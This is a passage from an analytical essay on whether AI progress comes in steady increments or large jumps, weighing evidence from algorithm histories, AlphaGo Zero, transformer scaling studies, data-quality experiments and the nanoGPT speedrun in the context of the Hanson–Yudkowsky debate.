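Hanson suggested that the distribution of patent values in computing, compared with other technologies, might be more relevant than citations. Patent values would estimate the monetary value of each invention, but many AI methods have no patent, and the values would reflect market power as well as technical merit. Measuring each innovation's compute-equivalent gain would give better evidence. The sample would have to include the minor changes that developers adopt without writing a paper, because omitting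 them makes any field look lumpier than it is. A large AI laboratory's records of every change it tried and the gain from each would come close to what DuPont's cost data provided for rayon.

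## Evidence from algorithms and game-playing programs

The size of an advance is easier to measure for algorithms than for patents or papers. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, so researchers can count the steps that an old and a new algorithm need and divide one by the other. This ratio doesn't depend on how much money the algorithm made or how often people cited it.

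### Rare, large steps

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of 113 families of algorithms, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. All the algorithms in a family solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem, *n*. Going from *n*² steps to *n* counts, for example, but halving the steps at every size does not.

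Nearly half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all. But 14% improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year, because their first algorithms needed exponentially more steps as the problem grew and later ones did not. Sherry and Thompson compared these rates with the speed of computer chips.

| Size of the problem | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
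|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problem sizes above about a trillion. Hardware improved smoothly, while algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps, with an average of only 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm.

A good example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of *n* positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander's first method, in 1977, took about *n*³ steps, and three improvements followed within five years.

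| Improvement | Steps needed | Gain for a list of 1,000 | Gain for a list of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenander's second method | *n*² | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| Shamos's method | *n* log *n* | 100 times | 50,000 times |
| Kadane's method | *n* | 10 times | 20 times |

Progress then stopped, because any algorithm has to read all *n* numbers. Grenander's second method supplied half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so progress was very lumpy. The table also shows that the size of an algorithmic advance depends on the size of the problem. In another family, algorithms for finding a point's nearest neighbour, the total gain is a factor of 15 for 100 points but about 4 million for 100 million points. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM may similarly grow with scale.

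Sherry and Thompson's rule for counting improvements makes progress look lumpier than it is. Algorithm families contain eight algorithms on average, but only 2.44 per family, counting the first, met the rule. To check whether the big improvements hid extra computation, the researchers worked out more exact step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The gains were almost the same, so most of the big improvements were real. But this check leaves out the tuning that programmers do afterwards. The survey also excludes algorithms that give approximate answers, which include most machine learning methods.

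### A famous problem with little left to gain

Some theoretical advances have almost no practical effect. Sherry and Thompson mention a famous 1990 method for multiplying matrices that, as far as they know, nobody has ever implemented, because its fixed overhead is so large.

A recent case involves the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) showed how to find one without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the number of links. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this had been a huge open problem for decades. He quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified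 and clarified the proof.

The best earlier guarantee was very close to linear. According to Cristian's *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*, it contained one extra factor, the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. An algorithm that uses random choices had reached linear time on average in 1995. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved was optimal, but they could not prove how fast it was. *Minimum Spanning Tree*, an entry in a list of open problems, still gave its speed as unknown in August 2026. The new result implies that the 2002 algorithm has always run in linear time, so settling the question does not necessarily make any program faster.

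Follow-up work improved the guarantee by a larger factor. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, reports that the first explicit version of the new bound allowed 944 cost comparisons per link. Zadeh's own algorithm needs fewer than 5.824, a reduction by a factor of about 162. These numbers describe the worst case and count only comparisons, so they don't show how much faster the algorithm runs. But they show that a problem's importance to mathematicians, the gain from solving it and the gain from later refinements can be very different.

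### Steady progress in whole programs

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied how well programs performed rather than how many steps an algorithm needs in theory. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and that progress was fairly smooth over years. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

| Domain | Rate of progress | Pattern |
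|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 5–15% a year | Moderate on average, but very uneven between problems |
| Chess | 50 rating points a year | Steady from the 1960s, then a jump in 2008 and little progress up to 2013 |
| Go | One handicap stone a year | Steady over several years, jumpy from one year to the next |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 digits a year | Steady |
| Physics simulations | About half from software | Unclear |
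| Mixed integer programming | Speed doubled each year | Some versions brought over five times as much progress as others |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in accuracy | Mostly gradual, with faster recent progress in some vision tasks |

(Game playing is one domain in Grace's study, so chess and Go have separate rows here.)

Progress on Boolean satisfiability shows how an average can hide jumps. In these problems, a program must decide whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. Across 189 comparisons of problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, the best programs took on average 35% less time after two years. But some problems took almost as long as before, and others took only a tiny fraction of the time. In a separate collection, which a researcher picked to illustrate fast progress, the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds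 in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times, though part of it may have come from better hardware.

The choice of scale can also make the same progress look smooth or sudden. Chess programs have Elo ratings, in which a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%. Grace cites a 1991 estimate that a chess program needs six times the speed to look one move further ahead, and experiments from the 1970s in which each extra move added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. A program gaining 50 points a year would cover that range in 12 years, equivalent to a 216-fold increase in speed. Each year would add the same number of rating points, but the last four years would account for 84% of the increase in speed.

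Percentages can be equally misleading, because a small rise in accuracy can mean a large fall in errors. Programs that analyse the grammar of sentences were 90% accurate in 1992 and 93.2% accurate in 2008. If the tests were comparable, the programs were making about a third fewer errors by 2008.

Sherry and Thompson's large steps are therefore compatible with Grace's smooth curves. A complete program uses many algorithms, and a test suite contains many problems, so a large step in one algorithm or on one problem may hardly change the total. Developers also add many small improvements that Sherry and Thompson did not count. A reader of Hanson's blog gave an example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. By the reader's account, the winning program gained about 400 rating points in its last year of development. A couple of changes brought 80 points each, a few brought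 25 to 35, and many others brought less. If "a couple" means two, the largest changes supplied about 40% of the gain.

Hardware may also make progress smoother. Hanson suggests in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. Steady improvements in hardware would then produce fairly steady improvements in algorithms. This would explain why Grace found gains of similar size from both. Her sample may not be representative, however, because she selected domains where progress was easy to measure, and some of her sources had chosen examples that showed fast progress.

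Her findings are also old. AI Impacts notes that machine learning had sped up by 2017, and general AI models can now improve results in several of her domains at once. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) tested the model on mixed integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. He selected ten problems that people had failed to settle in nine years of work on commercial solvers and other algorithms. A single AI agent, averaging about half an hour per problem, outperformed all human-designed software, and it did the same on three other kinds of optimisation.

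The agent combined search procedures, proofs and existing solvers into a method for each problem. That fits Hanson's view that useful software is a complicated combination of tools, but a single general model assembled the combinations. Anthropic had reported similar results with 300 agents two weeks earlier, so the advance was not confined to one company.

### Old methods on new hardware

The most famous jump in computer vision came in October 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team used AlexNet to win ImageNet, a competition in which programs recognise the objects in photographs. In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that the team had an error rate of 15% when everyone else had about 25%, and that the result stunned the whole field.

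LeCun attributed the win chiefly to a very efficient program for graphics processors, chips that perform many simple calculations at the same time, rather than to a new principle. He wrote that the team had used his "good old convolutional net", a design that looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image, along with a few tricks. The program let the team train a network in about a week on a single machine, and they spent eight months trying out tricks and settings. That is enough time for about 35 full training runs, one after another, compared with three or four on a machine ten times slower.

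LeCun doesn't say how much of the gain came from the tricks and how much from faster training, and he had some reason to emphasise a design he had helped to develop. Still, his account suggests that most of the ingredients were old and that faster computation made them work. Hanson also argues that progress in image recognition looks much less unusual after accounting for the hardware and other resources that went into it. The result is therefore good evidence that an old idea can suddenly become much more useful, but weak evidence that a new insight can put one team far ahead.

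### AlphaGo Zero

Five years later, AlphaGo Zero became the main test case in the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Google's AI company DeepMind had already beaten leading Go players with earlier versions of AlphaGo. Those versions learned partly from human games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and learned without human games or handcrafted knowledge of strategy.

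AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Its network rated possible moves and estimated who would win, and a search procedure used these estimates to look ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's move choices and to predict the winner more accurately, which made the next search stronger. After three days the system had passed the best human players, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips.

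Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that these results favoured his side because DeepMind's program played better after discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Hanson expected such knowledge to prevent rapid gains. DeepMind also pulled ahead by building a much simpler system on its own, while Hanson expected AI companies to depend on specialised parts from many suppliers. Within about two years, programs had gone from being no match for professionals to being far better than any human. This happened without the self-improvement that Yudkowsky had emphasised in 2008, and he admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

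Hanson replied that the dispute was about the full range of tasks in the economy, of which Go is only one. He considered AlphaGo Zero a valuable addition to computing's stock of simple tools, but saw no reason to think it was the last one people would need, or even close to the last. He accepted that design matters a great deal in a simple tool, but claimed that it matters much less in the complicated combinations of tools that most jobs require.

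Yudkowsky's argument is strong for problems like Go, where a computer can generate its own experience. The rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear winner. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that these features make Go a special case, and pointed out that humans still needed centuries to learn the game. But self-play can't supply all knowledge. One of his readers noted that a person learns most facts about China from other people, and a general AI would have to do the same.

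His argument that the advance was local is weaker. He suggested that other groups couldn't build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's skill at using existing ideas, or both. These are advantages of a rich laboratory and don't require a secret insight into intelligence.

Hanson's reply about tools is fair, but it doesn't settle how general a single tool can become. One more tool makes little difference if each handles only one more kind of problem, but counting tools understates the effect of any that replace hundreds of specialised methods, as transformers have done.

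### How much one large result should count

Hanson also argued that if the sizes of innovations follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a very large one will occur occasionally even when small ones supply most of the progress. One very large innovation is therefore weak evidence about the distribution, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Whether this is right depends on how common large innovations are, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the smallest innovation has size 1, and a fraction *x*⁻ᵃ of innovations are larger than *x*, where *a* is the tail index. One innovation in 900 is larger than 30 if the index is 2, compared with one in 30 if the index is 1. Large innovations also account for a much larger share of total progress when the index is 1.

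Suppose a researcher has measured 100 innovations and estimates an index of 2. The standard estimate is the number of innovations divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their sizes, so that sum must be 50. Then an innovation of size 30 arrives. Since ln 30 is 3.4, the new estimate is

101 / (50 + 3.4) = 1.89.

A second innovation of the same size lowers the estimate to 1.80. If the researcher had measured only ten innovations, the estimate would fall from 2 to 1.31 and then to 1.02. The geologist in Hanson's earthquake comparison has long records of earthquakes of every size. Nobody has a comparable record of AI innovations, so a large innovation should change estimates more than a large earthquake would.

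How people came to notice the result also matters. Suppose the index is either 2 (smoother progress) or 1 (lumpier progress). A randomly chosen innovation is 15 times as likely to have size 30 if the index is 1. But people discuss AlphaGo Zero because it stood out among many results. If it was the largest of 100, the calculation must also include the chance that the other 99 were smaller, which is 90% with an index of 2 and 3.5% with an index of 1. The likelihood ratio then falls to 15 × 0.035 / 0.90, or about 0.6, which slightly favours smoother progress.

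| What the observer learns | Evidence for lumpier progress | A 10% belief in it becomes | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random innovation has size 30 | 15 to 1 | 63% | 94% |
| The largest of 100 has size 30 | 0.6 to 1 | 6% | 37% |
| The two largest of 100 both have size 30 | 9 to 1 | 50% | 90% |
| The largest of 100 has size 100 | 19 to 1 | 67% | 95% |

Hanson is right that two large results can be much stronger evidence than one, but a single result can also be strong evidence if it is large enough. His reply therefore depends on his judgement that AlphaGo was no larger an advance than earlier lumps in computing. Nobody has measured AlphaGo Zero on a scale that would test that judgement.

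A second result also has to be reasonably independent of the first. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, using much the same method, had beaten the leading chess program Stockfish after about a day of training. The result showed that the method worked beyond Go, but it was hardly a separate discovery. One of Yudkowsky's readers estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, and that Stockfish might have gained about as much from the same hardware. The comparison was crude because the two programs ran on very different kinds of chips.

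In a later comment on the same post, Kokotajlo suggested a better candidate, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It also used a simple design and a lot of compute, and it could do many tasks without special training for each. AlexNet is another candidate. But all three systems are neural networks that ran on chips that do many calculations at once, so they are not fully independent examples. They support the claim that one broad approach has produced much of AI's progress more strongly than the claim that separate large discoveries keep arriving.

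## Where the efficiency gains in language models came from

Nobody has measured how large an advance AlphaGo Zero was, but researchers have tried to measure the advances behind language models. In the best-known estimate of the total, Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which compounds to a factor of about 22,000 in a little under ten years. People have often attributed this gain to a steady stream of inventions, which would fit Hanson's view very well.

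The estimate can't show whether progress was steady, because Ho and colleagues assumed that it was. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains that their statistical model made efficiency grow exponentially with time and depend on nothing else. Such a model produces a smooth curve whether the gains came from one invention or many. The model also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this second assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

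Newer estimates of the rate of progress are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly reduction at 16 to 60 times for matching abilities that other models already have. Like the earlier estimates, these don't show how many innovations produced the gains. To learn that, researchers have to examine the models' components separately.

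### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they undid one improvement, left the rest of the model alone and measured how much more compute it then needed.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A better rule for adjusting the parameters during training (AdamW) | 1.67 |
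| A better way of representing word positions (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A better formula inside the network's units (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling signals (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for the size of each training step | less than 1.05 |

None of these improvements reaches a factor of 2, and their combined effect is smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by returning four components to roughly their 2017 versions. The separate gains from those components multiply to 3.55, but the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. When they included the switch from the LSTM, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

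They explain the shortfall with a comparison to cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. An engineer who swapped old parts into a modern car one at a time would therefore overestimate how much each new part had contributed. Similarly, someone who multiplies the gains reported in a hundred AI papers will get a total that no model ever achieved, and will give small innovations too much credit.

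### An advantage that grows with scale

The measured total of 7.9 is far below 22,000. Adding published estimates for improvements that the ablations left out, including better data, raises the total to about 76. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain comes from scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute.

To test this, they trained a series of LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they set this part at 1.9. The rest fell with training compute *C* according to a power law:

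loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable loss by 19% for a transformer and by 14% for an LSTM. The LSTM would need about 24 times as much compute, instead of ten, to match the transformer's improvement, so the transformer's advantage more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one, which suggests that the smaller improvements since 2017 have hardly changed how transformers scale.

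In these runs, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352.

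The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how large a model to train. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way.

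The mistake made little difference at first. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it multiplies efficiency by about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected it sooner partly because it hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it took a series of expensive runs.

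Combining these factors gives the following breakdown.

| Source | Gain at 2023 compute | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 8.13 | 100% |

This progress is extremely lumpy. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and the difference might come from better data, errors in the extrapolation or many innovations too small for anyone to have studied. But even if small innovations explained the whole difference, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction would account for about 70% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

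Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a factor of only about 7, or 20% of the total. A factor of 352 would raise its share to 59%. Much of the gain that seemed to come from many other inventions may therefore have come from the transformer's growing advantage.

### How one idea can look like steady invention

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as developers use more compute, which can look like a series of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, which divide a network into many parts and use only a few of them for each word. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against dense transformers, which use the whole network for every word. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the compute developers save by not using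 LSTMs, so the second is the one to use for judging whether they have found anything better since the transformer.

The gain from a scale-dependent innovation therefore has no fixed size. Counting the transformer's whole gain as one large advance makes sense when asking how much progress depends on a few ideas, although the gain would have appeared as a series of small improvements from year to year.

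Scale dependence also makes large ideas hard to recognise at first, though they become hard to miss as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a terrible implementation would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100 times instead of 1,000, so somebody would probably notice soon. If this is typical, growing compute makes some ideas both more valuable and easier for several teams to find.

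Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a reason to think that developers have invented more since 2017 than this evidence suggests. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months against their own recent methods, not against LSTMs. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, the company could test its new methods with 10²⁵ operations, the amount it used in 2025. The old methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a 2.5-fold gain.

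Scale dependence inflates the measured gain in this example, but about three-quarters of the gain remains on a logarithmic scale after correcting for it. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold gains each year. If companies measure progress against recent methods and find gains close to that size, they must have made substantial new discoveries. They have not published the data needed to check this.

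### How far to trust the breakdown

The largest weakness in Gundlach and colleagues' figures is how far they extrapolate beyond their experiments. Their biggest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and the runs took three days on eight GPUs. Epoch AI's essay describes the extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude as heroic.

A small error in the exponents makes a large difference when the curves are extrapolated this far. If the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% would reduce the total gain from 3,360 to 485, and widening it by 25% would raise the gain to 35,860. The conclusion about lumpiness is much less sensitive to such errors. With the other two factors unchanged, the transformer would supply 63% of the logarithmic gain in the first case and 78% in the second.

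The comparison also depends on a single kind of LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer because two layers did worse in their tests, and they tuned the learning rate as carefully for LSTMs as for transformers. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for SGD, an older training method. Researchers had thought SGD was much worse than AdamW for transformers until some of them found settings that removed most of the difference.

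The gain from mixtures of experts is also disputed. Gundlach and colleagues took their factor of 2 from earlier studies and treated it as constant. Forethought cites two other studies, which estimate a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰. Both found that the gain keeps growing with compute. Replacing 2 with 7 in the breakdown would raise the total gain to nearly 12,000 and reduce the transformer's share to 63%. Progress as a whole would still look more concentrated in a few ideas, because mixtures of experts would supply 21% and the Chinchilla correction 14%, leaving about 3% for everything else.

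How concentrated the progress looks also depends on what counts as one idea. The transformer, introduced in 2017, combined several. Its central mechanism, attention, had already improved translation programs in 2014, and the transformer added new ways of using it. Mixtures of experts have also improved through many refinements, such as better ways of sharing work among the experts. Comparing a finished design with the one it replaced credits all these improvements to a single change, just as crediting the whole fall in refining costs to the invention of fluid cracking would hide decades of engineering.

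Finally, the breakdown covers only the compute used in pretraining. It leaves out changes that make training faster without reducing the number of operations, and changes that stop large training runs from failing. It also leaves out nearly everything that happens after pretraining, including the training that produced reasoning models.

### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on text from the same collection. An experiment published in September 2026 varied the text as well. The researchers took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The 2019 recipe came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the 2025 recipe came from OLMo-2, an open model from the research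 institute Ai2.

With 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the progress. This is consistent with the breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. In both experiments, changes to the model since GPT-2 brought modest gains, at least in small models.

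Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44 times, but replacing the text and the recipe together improved efficiency by only about 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over the six years. The combined gain in the ablations was also smaller than the separate gains would suggest.

Nobody has divided the factor of 12 into individual innovations. The 2019 collection contained about nine billion word fragments from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections drew on much more of the web, and the best of them used trained classifiers to select text that helps a model learn. This kind of work seems likely to produce many small gains, since people can keep adding sources and improving filters, although the use of classifiers may have been a fairly large step. Progress was also uneven. The Pile, a well-known collection, did much worse than the older text, probably because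 its scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code were of little help on these tests.

The balance might be very different in the largest models. A small model can store only limited knowledge, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. Forethought describes research in which filtering text helps when compute is scarce but becomes harmful when there is enough of it. Changes to model design may instead help larger models more. Some of the most useful changes prevent failures that occur only in very large training runs, so experiments with small models show almost none of their benefit.

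Still, Ho suggests that better data might explain most software progress, although he is not sure that the numbers support this. As evidence, he cites spending on data, noting that the training-data supplier Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion, and the effects of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of its training compute, a more than 30-fold gain in training efficiency. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps them move ahead.

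If data is the main source of recent gains, progress since 2019 looks closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's, because it came from a lot of content that many people collected, wrote and checked, rather than from a theory of intelligence.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that every leading AI company regularly finds innovations he calls "compute multipliers". These frequently multiply efficiency by about 1.2, sometimes by about 2, and very occasionally by about 10. He guessed that together they improved efficiency about fourfold a year.

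Amodei did not say how often gains of each size occur, so his description could fit lumpy progress even though it sounds smooth. On a logarithmic scale, one tenfold gain equals about 13 gains of 1.2x. The small gains would contribute more than twice as much as the large ones if a company found 30 of them for each large one, but less than half as much if it found five. A company could reach a fourfold annual gain with eight small gains a year or one tenfold gain every 20 months.

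Byrnes doubts that total efficiency gains are close to fourfold a year, a rate that would compound to more than 16,000-fold over seven years. Even if progress was slower in the earlier years, he thinks Amodei's view implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold, which he finds far too large for a period in which developers kept using transformers. He estimates that changes to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

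Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, and utilization drops to 40% because the larger group is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%. Training is now 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, and the company may count this as an efficiency gain. But an outsider who assumed 60% utilization when counting the extra chips has already included that gain, and would be wrong to multiply by 1.5. Byrnes adds that such gains are limited because utilization can't exceed 100%.

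Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, while Amodei knows more about training them than almost anyone. Amodei also has access to unpublished methods. Byrnes's objection is strongest as a point about accounting, and weaker as an estimate of what companies have discovered in secret.

To check his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might divide:

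| Source | Possible factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% |
| Tuning for particular hardware | 2.5 | 14% |

These numbers are rough guesses that Byrnes chose to show that his account could fit the total. If they are about right, no single advance dominated the period after GPT-2, and each row probably contains many separate improvements. He leaves out some important changes, such as methods that let models handle much longer texts and training with human feedback, because he doesn't know how to express them as efficiency gains.

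### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Each new record comes with its code and a description of what changed, so the contest provides a nearly complete history of changes, which studies of lumpiness usually lack.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied the 77 training-speed records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, making it 31 times faster. On average, each record was less than 5% faster than the one before. METR's researcher classified each idea by originality and difficulty. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or changing a setting, made training 21 times faster, which is 89% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale.

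Many records improved on the previous one by much less than the average. In 2025, after months with little movement, the record fell from about three minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Individual changes typically saved between 0.2% and 3% of the training time. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that almost all the gains in the speedrun came from training with fewer operations, rather than from getting more speed out of the chips.

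METR's classification understates the role of larger ideas. Ideas that contributors took directly from published papers or software produced a factor of 6.7, compared with 1.6 for ideas invented in the contest. One record brought a 30% speedup by switching to FlexAttention, a new library that was harder to write than to adopt. A contest that starts well behind the research frontier will make progress through easy steps, because other people have already done the difficult ones. The contest's records also omit every idea that failed.

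Until October 2026, the speedrun was one of the best examples of smooth progress in AI. That month, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 seconds with one idea. The model receives hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive words or word fragments. This sixfold speedup was larger than all the earlier improvements since the start of 2025 combined. On a log scale, it accounts for about 30% of the 400-fold speedup since May 2024.

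The jump shows how easily a long series of small advances can mislead. In a heavy-tailed distribution, even a fairly long series may not include the largest value, which substantially changes the estimated distribution when it appears. After 77 records, an analyst could have estimated the distribution of sizes with some confidence and concluded that a sixfold step was practically impossible. That step came after dozens of people had spent more than two years looking for improvements to the same small program.

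It's much less clear that Brunborg's idea would matter for the largest models. The speedrun model has only 124 million parameters, and a much larger model might learn the same patterns without help. METR warns that methods that work only in small models probably won't transfer. But other ideas from the speedrun have proved useful at scale, including Muon, a method for adjusting parameters during training that first appeared in the third record and later helped train large models such as Kimi K2.

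The speedrun also supports the idea that efficiency gains are smaller at small scale. METR cites two analyses of progress since GPT-2 which find that the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. The experiment with yearly recipes and text collections found almost the same rate, 1.57. These rates are well below Ho and colleagues' estimate of nearly threefold a year, which drew on models of many sizes. The difference is consistent with some gains appearing only when developers use more compute.

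### Progress since 2023

Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown stops in 2023, and the sources of progress may have changed since. Kaplan, whose 2020 formula the Chinchilla team corrected, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years.

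His colleague Sam McCandlish added the same day that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A reader replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

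Anthropic's account is hard to explain through the transformer's growing advantage alone. That advantage grows only when developers increase training compute, so if compute has contributed less than better methods, developers must have found other improvements. Epoch AI's essay had already made the similar point that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent innovations did.

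But Anthropic's statements don't show whether the individual gains were large or small. "Algorithmic progress" often means everything except compute, so it can include a new architecture, a thousand better training examples or a new way of training models to reason. Kaplan's conclusion would be the same whether the gains came from one tenfold multiplier or 13 small ones. Anthropic could answer the question by publishing the size of each multiplier it has found, without revealing how they work.

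Much of the apparent conflict between these accounts comes from their different starting dates. The transformer dominates any history that begins before 2017. In a history that begins with GPT-2 in 2019, the transformer is already in place, and the gains come from data, learning methods and engineering, with no single idea supplying most of them. Hanson's description fits the years after the transformer fairly well, but in those years people were largely improving and enlarging that one invention. The speedrun also shows that a few years of small steps are weak evidence that the next step will be small.

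## Whether AI capabilities have risen steadily or in jumps

To learn whether AI has improved steadily, and not just become cheaper to train, researchers have to track what the best models can do, whatever mix of compute, data and ideas produced them. Most tests are a poor guide because they are useful only for a short time. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, and at either end the test can't distinguish one model from a much better one.

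### Two ways to track capability

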